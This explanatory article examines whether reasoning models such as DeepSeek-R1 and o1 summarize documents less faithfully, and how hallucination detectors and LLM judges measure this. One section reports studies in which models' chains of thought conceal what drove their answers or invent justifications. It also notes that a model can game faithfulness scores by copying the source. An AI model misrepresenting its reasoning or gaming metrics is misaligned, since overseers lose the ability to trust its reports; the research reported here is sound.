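# Do reasoning models summarize and answer from documents less faithfully?

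## Reasoning models and writing from a supplied text

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI introduced an early one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, but R1 summarized documents less faithfully than DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3. *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, reported unsupported statements in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. News outlets covered the finding within weeks of R1's release, including Semafor in *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025).

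The errors can be very small. In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Chenyu Xu and Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara describe an article made up of a title, "Weekly Idol", and one sentence naming the show's hosts, the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. R1's summary, which at sixteen words was three words longer than the article, opened with "Weekly Idol is a South Korean television show" and then repeated the hosts' names.

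The show is South Korean, but the article doesn't mention a country, and Vectara's standard prompt instructs models to answer "solely by the text in the passage provided". Vectara therefore counts "South Korean" as a hallucination, though a "benign" one, meaning that general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it. The word "television" is also missing from the article, but Xu and Mendelevitch don't count it as a hallucination.

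Summarizing a document, answering questions from it, and rewriting it are all grounded tasks, meaning that the response must rest on text the user or the software provides. A Google benchmark, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), covers all three. Each prompt pairs a request with a full document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the response has to be "fully grounded" in that document. The prompt writers were told to avoid anything requiring creativity, expert knowledge, or mathematical or logical reasoning, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which reuses the prompts. So these tasks require little of what reasoning models do best.

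Businesses encounter grounded tasks mostly through retrieval-augmented generation. For example, a company may want a chatbot that answers questions about its own contracts and manuals. Language models didn't learn these documents in training because they are private or too recent, so the software searches them for passages relevant to the user's question, adds the passages to the prompt, and instructs the model to answer from them alone. The company can then trace each answer to a document and change the documents without retraining the model. These benefits depend on the model keeping to the passages. If a support bot adds a refund condition it learned in training from another firm's policy, the customer has no way of noticing. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* defends its use of a summarization test on the grounds that a model in a retrieval system works as a summarizer of search results.

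### Faithfulness and factuality

The word "hallucination" can refer to text that is factually wrong or to text that conflicts with a source the model was given. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), a separate project despite its name, uses it for both. A faithful summary contains only what the source text supports, even if the source is wrong, while factuality means agreement with the world, regardless of the source.

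The Weekly Idol article provides an example of every combination because it is out of date. Jeong and Defconn both left the show in 2018.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the article** | Jeong Hyeong-don is a comedian. | Jeong Hyeong-don and Defconn host the show. |
| **Not supported by the article** | The show is South Korean. | The show is Japanese. |

A test of faithfulness accepts the outdated claim about the hosts and rejects the correct claim about the country, while a test of factuality does the reverse. If a model had learned in training that the hosts were gone and silently corrected the article, it would lose marks for faithfulness. That penalty is right for a law firm that wants a summary of a witness statement, because the summary has to report what the witness claimed and let others judge whether it is true. The same penalty seems odd for a television listing.

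Not all evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more applies to summaries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones. Several of those studies used benchmarks such as SimpleQA, which consist of short factual questions with no document attached. Errors on these benchmarks come from misremembering facts, and a model could well do that without straying from a document in its prompt, or the reverse.

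### How a reasoning model writes its answer

Every language model of this kind writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text that precedes it. Given an article and a request for a summary, an ordinary model starts on the summary straight away. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, often a long one, and only then the summary. Wang and colleagues express this as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$: from a request $x$ and a context $C$ (here the source text), the model $\mathcal{M}$ produces a trace $T$ and an answer $A$. Written out token by token, the probability of a given trace and answer is

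$$P(T, A \mid x, C) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid x, C, t_{<i}) \; \prod_j P(a_j \mid x, C, T, a_{<j})$$

where $t_i$ and $a_j$ are the tokens of the trace and of the answer, and $t_{<i}$ and $a_{<j}$ are the tokens already written in each. For a model that answers directly, the first product disappears and $T$ drops out of the second.

That extra $T$ is the only mechanical difference when the model writes. When R1 summarizes the Weekly Idol article, it draws on both the article and a trace, which is almost certainly longer than the thirteen-word article. The trace might contain a careful list of what the article supports, or it might equally contain a passing remark that the show is South Korean. Either can influence the summary, just as the article can.

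R1 writes its reasoning trace between tags before the answer, so anyone can check whether an unsupported addition to its summary of a document appeared first in the trace. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for o1, which limits research on its summaries. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI says it hides the raw chain of thought and shows users a model-generated summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden text.

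Models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. The forecasting group AI Futures describes the procedure in a footnote to *Making sense of OpenAI's models*. The model works through a difficult problem in a chain of thought, and a program grades the answer. Training makes successful solutions more likely and poor ones less likely. The program can compare a final number with the known result in mathematics, or run code against test cases in programming.

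In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained R1's precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in this way. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward covered only correctness and format. R1 itself went through several more stages of training, some of them on ordinary writing. Rewards for correctness are hard to apply to summaries, which don't end in a number that a program can check. In the paper's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the DeepSeek team acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to design for tasks such as writing.

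### The model pairs

Researchers pair a reasoning model with a non-reasoning relative. Unrelated models differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them would show little about the effect of reasoning. Three pairs recur in this literature: DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and o1, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, both from Alibaba's Qwen team. These models are old, and OpenAI has deprecated o1, but much of the published evidence concerns them.

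Ideally, the two models in a pair share a base model, which is the network after its initial training on a very large body of text and before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Models from the same base start with the same stored knowledge, so if one adds more unsupported material to its summaries, the cause must be the later training or the reasoning.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best-documented pair. Both were built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports in an appendix that the team also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for non-reasoning tasks when it trained R1. Vectara calls V3 the "predecessor" of R1, which is correct in terms of release dates, but R1 was built from the shared base model, not from V3 itself.

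The Qwen pair is nearly as well documented, but two Qwen reasoning models have almost the same name. Qwen released *QwQ-32B-Preview*, an experimental model, in November 2024 and *QwQ-32B* in March 2025. Both model cards list Qwen2.5-32B as the base. Vectara's published comparison tested the preview against Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the assistant version of the same base. Qwen warned that the preview could mix languages and reason in circles without reaching a conclusion, so a poor result for it may partly reflect an unfinished product.

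OpenAI does not disclose which base model each of its reasoning models was built on, so any link between GPT-4o and o1 is a guess. AI Futures inferred from the models' knowledge cutoffs and prices that o1 was probably GPT-4o with added reasoning training. The prices don't help much here, since o1-preview cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at launch, according to the newsletter item *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, while GPT-4o cost $5 and $15. The guess may still be right, but a gap between these two models is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning training than a gap between V3 and R1.

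Vectara also tested two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "thinking" version. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) suspect that these two also share a base model, but they found no public information to confirm it.

### The other meaning of "faithful"

Chua and Evans find that reasoning models are more faithful. This doesn't contradict Vectara's result, because they measured whether the factors that drove a model's answer appear in its chain of thought.

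In one study, researchers added a cue to multiple-choice questions, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue made a model switch its answer, a second model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence. With the professor cue, R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time and V3 7% of the time. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no planted cues. They asked models both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and looked for models that kept giving the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. By their criteria, 0.37% of R1's question pairs were unfaithful, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small non-reasoning model.

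Neither experiment involved a source text, so neither shows whether R1's summaries are safe to use. The faithfulness of a reasoning trace and the faithfulness of a summary are different properties, and a model can easily have one without the other. Suppose R1's trace had contained the thought that Weekly Idol is South Korean and that readers would like to know it. The trace would then be an accurate account of how the words got into the summary, but the summary would still be unfaithful to the article. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers hallucination and the faithfulness of reasoning under separate headings.

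Arcuschin and colleagues observed something close to the problem of unsupported statements when they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two thinking budgets, which limit how much a model may reason before it answers. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the model declined to answer some questions for lack of information, but with 64,000 it wrote a longer chain of thought on those questions and ended up inventing reasons for a yes or a no. This happened on only a small number of questions, however, and the model was working from stored knowledge, with no document to constrain its answers.

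The question for grounded tasks is whether reasoning before answering raises the share of unsupported statements in the answer, given the same source text and request, and if so, why. Error counts can show whether R1 makes more errors than V3, but they cannot explain the difference by themselves, because R1 both writes a trace before the summary and went through different training to learn to do so.

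## How faithfulness to a source is measured

Almost every measure of faithfulness builds on entailment, a relation between two texts called the premise and the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. Researchers in natural language inference, the field that studies this relation, classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction, or neutral, which means the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. In a test of summaries, the source text is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. Both neutral and contradictory statements count against the summary.

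A summary can be vaguer than its source but not more specific, because entailment runs in one direction. In an example from Vectara, "I visited Iowa" entails "I visited the United States", but not the reverse. Even this inference requires knowing that Iowa is in the United States, which the source sentence doesn't state. Anyone who builds a measure of faithfulness has to decide how much background knowledge of this kind to allow.

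Take a source of three sentences:

> The Øresund Bridge opened in July 2000. It carries a motorway and a railway between Copenhagen and Malmö. Drivers pay a toll to cross it.

And a summary of it:

> The Øresund Bridge opened in July 2000. It carries a motorway and a railway between Copenhagen and Malmö, Sweden.

Malmö is in Sweden, but the source doesn't mention the country. The summary also leaves out the toll.

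### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a fairly small language model built only to compare two texts. Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), takes a source and a summary and scores how well the source supports the summary, from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

The first version, HHEM-1.0, was built on Microsoft's DeBERTa model. According to Vectara, it was trained first on general entailment data and then on three labeled datasets, FEVER, Vitamin C and PAWS. It could process only 512 tokens, including both source and summary. HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download, is built on Google's T5 and has no fixed limit. Vectara keeps most of its training data confidential, but Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, disclose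 that the data included the training portion of RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with hallucinations marked by people.

Vectara publishes a few sample scores for the open version. With "The capital of France is Berlin" as the source, the true statement that the capital is Paris correctly gets 0.01. "I am in United States" gets 0.65 when the source is "I am in California", and the reverse pair gets 0.13. So some statements that rely on everyday geography can score above the cut-off, and the bridge summary might too. HHEM scores the whole summary at once, so 0.45 would make all of it a hallucination and 0.55 would make all of it faithful, without singling out the word "Sweden" in either case.

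The score also depends on the version of the scoring model. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes a summary of a short passage about the film *Boyhood* that added the names of a director and two writers. HHEM-1.0 gave the summary a score of 0.98, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26. Hallucination rates from different versions of the leaderboard therefore can't be compared directly.

Vectara also sells a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, which covers eleven languages and handles long sources better. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares it with the open version on RAGTruth's summaries. At every source length tested, the commercial version caught at least 76% of the unfaithful summaries and the open version at most 38%. Vectara sells the version that did better, but the open version's poor result is credible because Vectara had trained it on RAGTruth data and had no reason to understate its own free product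 by that much. It isn't entirely clear which version the leaderboard uses, since Tamber and colleagues name HHEM-2.1-Open and the company's blog names HHEM-2.3.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

Early attempts to use entailment models on whole summaries did badly. One model was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. These models were trained on pairs of single sentences, and *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) showed that they work much better on single sentences. In the paper's example, a model was given a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary all at once. It assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the last summary sentence.

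SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. The result is a grid of entailment probabilities $E_{ij}$, with a row for each source sentence $i$ and a column for each summary sentence $j$. The simpler of its two versions takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support that any one source sentence offers, and averages these over the $N$ summary sentences:

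$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

For the bridge, the grid might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source sentence 1** | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| **Source sentence 2** | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| **Source sentence 3** | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| **Highest** | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The score is the average of 0.99 and 0.40, or about 0.70. Adding accurate sentences can raise this average without fixing any errors. If the summary had also copied the sentence about the toll, the score would rise to 0.79 with "Sweden" still in place.

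The second version of SummaC uses the whole column and not just its highest value, because a single maximum may be a fluke of the entailment model. It sorts each column's probabilities into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence. This version reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six older datasets. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful summaries that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing gets 50%.)

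AlignScore, from 2023, has the same structure as SummaC but uses larger pieces of the source. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). The bridge source fits into one chunk, so AlignScore could combine evidence from all three of its sentences, which SummaC can't do. AlignScore's model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task, but it can still be brittle. When a source gave the height of some mountains as "about 2,000 ft", it scored a claim of "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and the same claim written "2000 ft" at 0.02.

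### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict. Google's FACTS Grounding is the most carefully documented example. The team tried seven prompts on each of three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and kept the prompt for each judge whose verdicts best matched human labels.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* prints the full prompt used for its Gemini and GPT-4o judges. The judge labels each sentence of a response as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not needing support (a greeting, for instance). To label a sentence "supported", the judge must quote an excerpt from the source that fully entails it. The judge may not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". A response fails if any sentence is unsupported or contradictory.

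Under these rules, the bridge summary passes if the judge considers it trivial that Malmö is in Sweden, and otherwise fails. Judges may well disagree on this. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of the model's responses that the judge passes, and Google averages the three judges' scores. If two judges failed the bridge summary and one passed it, it would count as a third of an accurate response. Google uses several judges because models tend to rate their own outputs higher than those of other models, by an average of 3.23% in its data.

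If this test measured only grounding, a model could do well by writing almost nothing. In Google's example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the model answers that the company "faced challenges", which is fully grounded but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request, and a response that all three reject counts as inaccurate, however well grounded it is. This check lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a second version of the benchmark, which keeps the documents, the requests and the check but slightly changes the judge prompt and replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

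### FaithJudge

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built at Vectara, gives the judge annotated examples. Before assessing a new summary, the judge sees other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. Each marked passage has a label and, where there is one, a reference to the relevant part of the source.

Suppose an earlier summary described Malmö as a Swedish port, and annotators marked "Swedish" as absent from the source but harmless. The judge would receive this example before the new summary, so it would have evidence of how strictly people treat an added country. It would still have to return a yes or a no.

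FaithJudge only works on articles that people have already annotated. The annotated summaries came from older models, none of them a reasoning model. If reasoning models make new kinds of errors, these summaries will be less useful as examples for finding them.

### Counting claims

Other methods break the response into small factual claims and check each one. *HalluScan* (2026) states the usual formula, which in words is

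$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

The bridge summary can be split into five claims: the bridge opened in July 2000, it carries a motorway, it carries a railway, it runs between Copenhagen and Malmö, and Malmö is in Sweden. The source supports four of them, so the summary is 80% faithful. But a language model usually does the splitting, and it could just as well count the motorway and the railway as one claim. The same summary would then be 75% faithful, with three of four claims supported.

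The score also depends on the judge's instructions. *HalluScan* has its judge check claims against the provided context "and general knowledge". A judge that followed this literally could accept the claim about Sweden, which would give a score of 100%.

The five approaches therefore produce quite different kinds of figures:

| Measure | Result for the bridge summary | Figure for a model |
|---|---|---|
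| HHEM | One score, above or below 0.5 | Share of summaries below 0.5 |
| SummaC, AlignScore | 0.70 with the invented grid (SummaC) | Average score |
| FACTS Grounding | Pass or fail from each judge | Share passed, averaged over judges |
| FaithJudge | Pass or fail | Share failed |
| Claim counting | 80% | Average share of supported claims |

If a model writes a hundred summaries, each with four supported claims and one unsupported one, its hallucination rate is 100% when a single unsupported claim counts against the whole summary, and 20% when claims are counted individually. Both figures are correct, but converting one into the other requires knowing how many claims each summary contains and how the errors are spread among them. A reader who sees "15% hallucinations" for one model and "5%" for another has to check whether each figure is a percentage of summaries or of claims.

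### How well the measures agree with people

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is Vectara's test of how well hallucination detectors handle difficult cases. It uses passages from the Vectara leaderboard, each summarized by ten models, on which popular detectors disagreed most often. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect span. The published set had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

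The annotators used three labels for anything that wasn't clearly consistent with the source. "Unwanted" means a clear hallucination that either contradicts the passage or has no support in the passage or general knowledge. "Benign" covers harmless additions, such as "South Korean" in the Weekly Idol summary and presumably "Sweden". "Questionable" covers cases where people could reasonably disagree about whether the text is a hallucination.

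On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between annotators could be as low as 0 in the first round. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, but only 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable ones.

Hallucination detectors did little better than guessing in a test by Bao and colleagues, who counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and the rest as consistent. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7%, while HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7% and HHEM-2.1-Open 51.4%. These figures understate how well the detectors work in general, because the test consists of hard cases. Bao and colleagues used disagreements among detectors to choose the passages, and HHEM-2.1-Open was one of those detectors.

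Tamber and colleagues ran a wider comparison on FaithBench and three other human-labeled datasets, this time leaving out the benign and questionable summaries. Some of their results for balanced accuracy, in percent:

| Method | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
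| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o, FACTS prompt | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini (high), FACTS prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

AlignScore and HHEM both perform best on AggreFact, whose summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT. Large LLM judges clearly outperform them on summaries by more recent models. Splitting summaries into claims greatly improves HHEM's performance on FaithBench but worsens it on TofuEval.

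FaithJudge brought the largest gain. With o3-mini as the judge, annotated examples raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. It still missed 74 of the 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It was least reliable on benign additions, such as the word "Sweden". Of the 84 summaries whose worst error was benign, it passed 50 and flagged 34.

FACTS Grounding's judges are also more lenient than their strict prompt suggests. When Google checked them against human labels, GPT-4o passed 32% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. The newer judges aren't obviously better. On a test set for the second version, the published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 passed about a third of the ungrounded responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash about half. GPT-5 also failed roughly a quarter of the grounded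 ones. Because 79% of the responses in that set were grounded, a judge that passed everything would have been right more often than either model, so accuracy is a poor guide here.

Errors like these distort hallucination rates in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Let $h$ be the true share of unfaithful summaries, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. Then

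$$\text{reported rate} = r\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

On RAGTruth's summaries, Vectara's figures for HHEM-2.1-Open give $r$ = 32% and $f$ = 3%. At those rates, a model that is unfaithful 20% of the time would have a reported rate of 8.8%, and one that is unfaithful 5% of the time would have a reported rate of 4.5%, so a fourfold difference would appear as about a twofold one. This assumes that $r$ and $f$ are the same for both models. If one model's errors are more blatant, or its style sets off more false alarms, the reported gap could be wider than the real one, or could appear where there is no real gap. The datasets in the table contain no text by reasoning models, so they don't show whether this happens when R1 is compared with V3.

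Human labels are also open to dispute. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people rechecked two older summarization datasets while reading reasons and evidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. They often sided with the models against the original annotators, and measured accuracy rose by 2% to 9%. Some of the original labels must have been careless, but the models' fluent arguments could also have swayed the reviewers. *Averaging Bias* (2026) hid the models' verdicts from its annotator, who labeled 492 individual sentences. The judge Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

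### Long documents

Most of this evidence concerns texts many times shorter than contracts and reports. Half of FaithBench's passages have between 106 and 380 words, and the longest document in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens, according to *Fast and Faithful* (2026).

In Vectara's comparison of its own detectors, longer sources did not consistently lower accuracy. On interview transcripts, the open version's balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 63% once the source exceeded 4,608 characters (only two or three pages), while the commercial version's stayed at 78%. On meeting transcripts, both were more accurate on the longer sources.

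In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six automatic metrics, including SummaC and AlignScore, on science fiction stories, court judgments and sets of research papers. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries without changing the meaning, for example by paraphrasing or swapping in synonyms. A sound metric would give the same score before and after, but none of the six did so consistently, and AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on paraphrased summaries of judgments. No one checked the rewrites by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning. Still, if rewording alone can change a score, two models that write equally faithful summaries in different styles could get different scores.

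Mujahid and colleagues also varied how much of the source they gave the metric. To score a summary sentence, their software finds the most similar sentences in the document and passes them to the metric, with or without the sentences around them. AlignScore's average for the same court summaries was 0.36 with no neighboring sentences and 0.64 with two on each side. They had no human labels for these documents, so their results show that the score is unstable but not which setting is more accurate.

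*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,224 human-labeled answers to questions about supplied texts. Half the texts are under 2,800 characters, but the longest has 94,000. Existing detectors had plenty of room for improvement, and a plain LLM judge was competitive with specialized detectors.

The same paper gives a reason to distrust tests built from planted errors. A detector trained on examples scored 99.6% on a dataset in which a model had been told to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made unprompted. (The score is F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Planted errors are apparently easy to recognize, yet the tests with the longest documents rely on them. *Fast and Faithful* inserted errors into half of its 337 responses, whose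 documents average about 17,500 tokens. *LongNovel* (2026) goes up to 100,000 tokens of fiction and mixes real model summaries with human-written ones that a model had corrupted. It reports that the task is still hard for current models. There is very little evidence on whether any detector is reliable on natural errors in documents that long.

### What a rate can hide

A hallucination rate depends on which summaries are counted. Vectara treats any response of five words or fewer as a refusal and excludes it from the rate. Suppose ten of a hundred articles are garbled. One model summarizes all hundred and makes errors in five of the garbled ones and two of the others, for a rate of 7%. Another declines the ten garbled articles and makes the same two errors in the remaining ninety, for a rate of 2.2%. The second model may be better, since declining a garbled article is often sensible, but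 the two are equally faithful on the ninety articles both attempted. FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge avoid this problem by counting a response that doesn't do the task as a failure.

Length has a larger effect. If each claim in a summary has a probability $p$ of being unsupported, independently of the others, then a summary of $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

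If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a summary of five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error and one of twenty claims has a 33% chance. On any test that fails a whole summary for one error, a model that writes more will therefore have a higher hallucination rate, even if its error rate per claim is the same. Real errors aren't independent, so the size of the effect will differ, but longer summaries will still fail more often. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often predicted the hallucination label as well as sophisticated detectors did. A fair comparison between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning relative has to report the length of their summaries.

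Copying the source is the safest way for a model to stay faithful to it. If the word "Sweden" were removed, the bridge summary would be the first two sentences of the source, and it would score close to perfect on every measure described here. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying part or all of the article. Rephrasing and condensing carry more risk of error, so a low hallucination rate may reflect cautious wording more than understanding of the text.

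The summary also omits the toll, but none of the five measures lowers its score for that, because they all test whether the source supports what the summary says. A summary of a drug leaflet could leave out the one dangerous interaction and still pass them all. Detecting an omission would require starting from the source and deciding what a good summary should include. FACTS Grounding does check for unhelpful responses, but this catches only the worst cases, since all three of its original judges had to agree before a response was disqualified.

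## What Vectara's tests found

Vectara's rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 come from a test in early 2025, soon after R1's release. Both models summarized the same set of about a thousand short documents, most of them CNN and Daily Mail articles, and HHEM-2.1 scored the summaries.

Vectara also scored the summaries with the LLM judges from FACTS Grounding, two at a time, and repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o:

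| Scored by | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1 has a higher rate than V3 under all four methods, but the size of the gap varies. R1's rate is nearly four times V3's when measured by HHEM and about one and a half times V3's when measured by the judges.

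Converting these percentages into numbers of summaries requires knowing how many documents there were. In *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara says it computed the rates from the 831 documents that every model had summarized, but that can't be right for the 2025 figures. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports Vectara's rate for another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, as 0.795%. No whole number of summaries out of 831 gives that percentage, but 8 out of 1,006 does. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), a study of how hallucinations arise that uses the same dataset, also says the dataset has 1,006 documents.

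Out of 1,006 summaries from each model, HHEM flagged about 144 of R1's and 39 of V3's as unfaithful, a gap of 105. The judges found a gap of only 11 to 14. HHEM flagged at least 100 more of R1's summaries than any pair of judges did, so either HHEM wrongly flagged many summaries or the judges missed many errors. Google's own checks had already shown that these judges were lenient. Vectara later had five people review 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged only one summary. The reviewers mostly agreed with HHEM about R1, although they considered most of R1's additions benign.

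The gap that HHEM found is too large to be due to chance. It is 10.4 percentage points, and with about a thousand summaries per model, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points. The pairs of judges found gaps of only 1.1 to 1.4 points, with margins of about 1.4 to 1.7, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance. These margins treat the two sets of summaries as independent, but both models summarized the same articles, so the true margins are probably somewhat narrower. All three pairs of judges found a gap in the same direction, but each judge belongs to two of the pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

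### The disagreement over o1

HHEM gives OpenAI's o1 a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o, but all three pairs of judges give it a lower one. Two of those pairs include GPT-4o, which was judging its own summaries. Models tend to rate their own output generously, but that bias would have helped GPT-4o, so it can't explain o1's lower rate.

However, the differences between o1 and GPT-4o are too small to rule out chance. HHEM failed about nine more of o1's summaries than of GPT-4o's, while the judges failed about five fewer of o1's. The simplest reading is that both models made few errors and were about equally faithful on these documents.

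Vectara concluded that it was "still too early" to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful. It suggested that DeepSeek might have avoided much of the problem with more careful training, since OpenAI's models seemed to lose less faithfulness as they gained reasoning ability.

Vectara also suggested that HHEM may be better than LLM judges at catching hallucinations, because the judges detected the increase from V3 to R1, which was large according to HHEM, but not the slight increase from GPT-4o to o1. This assumes that the slight increase was real; if o1 was no worse than GPT-4o, there was no increase for the judges to detect.

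### Four pairs of models

In its follow-up, Vectara observed that reasoning models "often seemed to have higher hallucination rates" and listed four pairs. The table adds the average length of each model's summaries from *Hallucination Leaderboard*, as of August 2025:

| Non-reasoning model | Rate | Words | Reasoning model | Rate | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 88 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 77 |
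| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 78 | o1 | 2.4% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | 60 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 1.8% | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | 68 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 202 |

The reasoning model has the higher rate in every pair, but the gaps for Google (0.5 points) and OpenAI (0.9 points) are within the margin of error. If reasoning made no difference, all four gaps would still go in the same direction one time in eight by chance, so the agreement among the pairs isn't strong evidence either. The case for a general pattern depends almost entirely on R1 and the Qwen preview.

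The preview's summaries were three times as long as those of its non-reasoning relative, which gave them more chances for an error. If the two Qwen models made independent errors at the same rate per word, tripling the length would raise the hallucination rate from 3.0% to about 8.6%. That leaves roughly half of the preview's 16.1% rate unexplained by length. The preview was an experimental release with known faults, which may account for some of the remainder. Some of the extra words may also have been reasoning that it wrote into its answers.

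Length doesn't explain R1's result, since its summaries averaged eleven words shorter than V3's. Refusals don't either, because both models summarized essentially every document. V3 and R1 are therefore the only pair of the four with a large gap and no obvious flaw in the comparison.

### The spread of the scores

A hallucination rate is only the share of HHEM scores below 0.5. Vectara also published the mean, median and standard deviation of the scores for the DeepSeek and OpenAI models. The last column of the table gives the smallest standard deviation possible given each model's hallucination rate and mean score.

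| Model | Rate | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| V3 | 3.9% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
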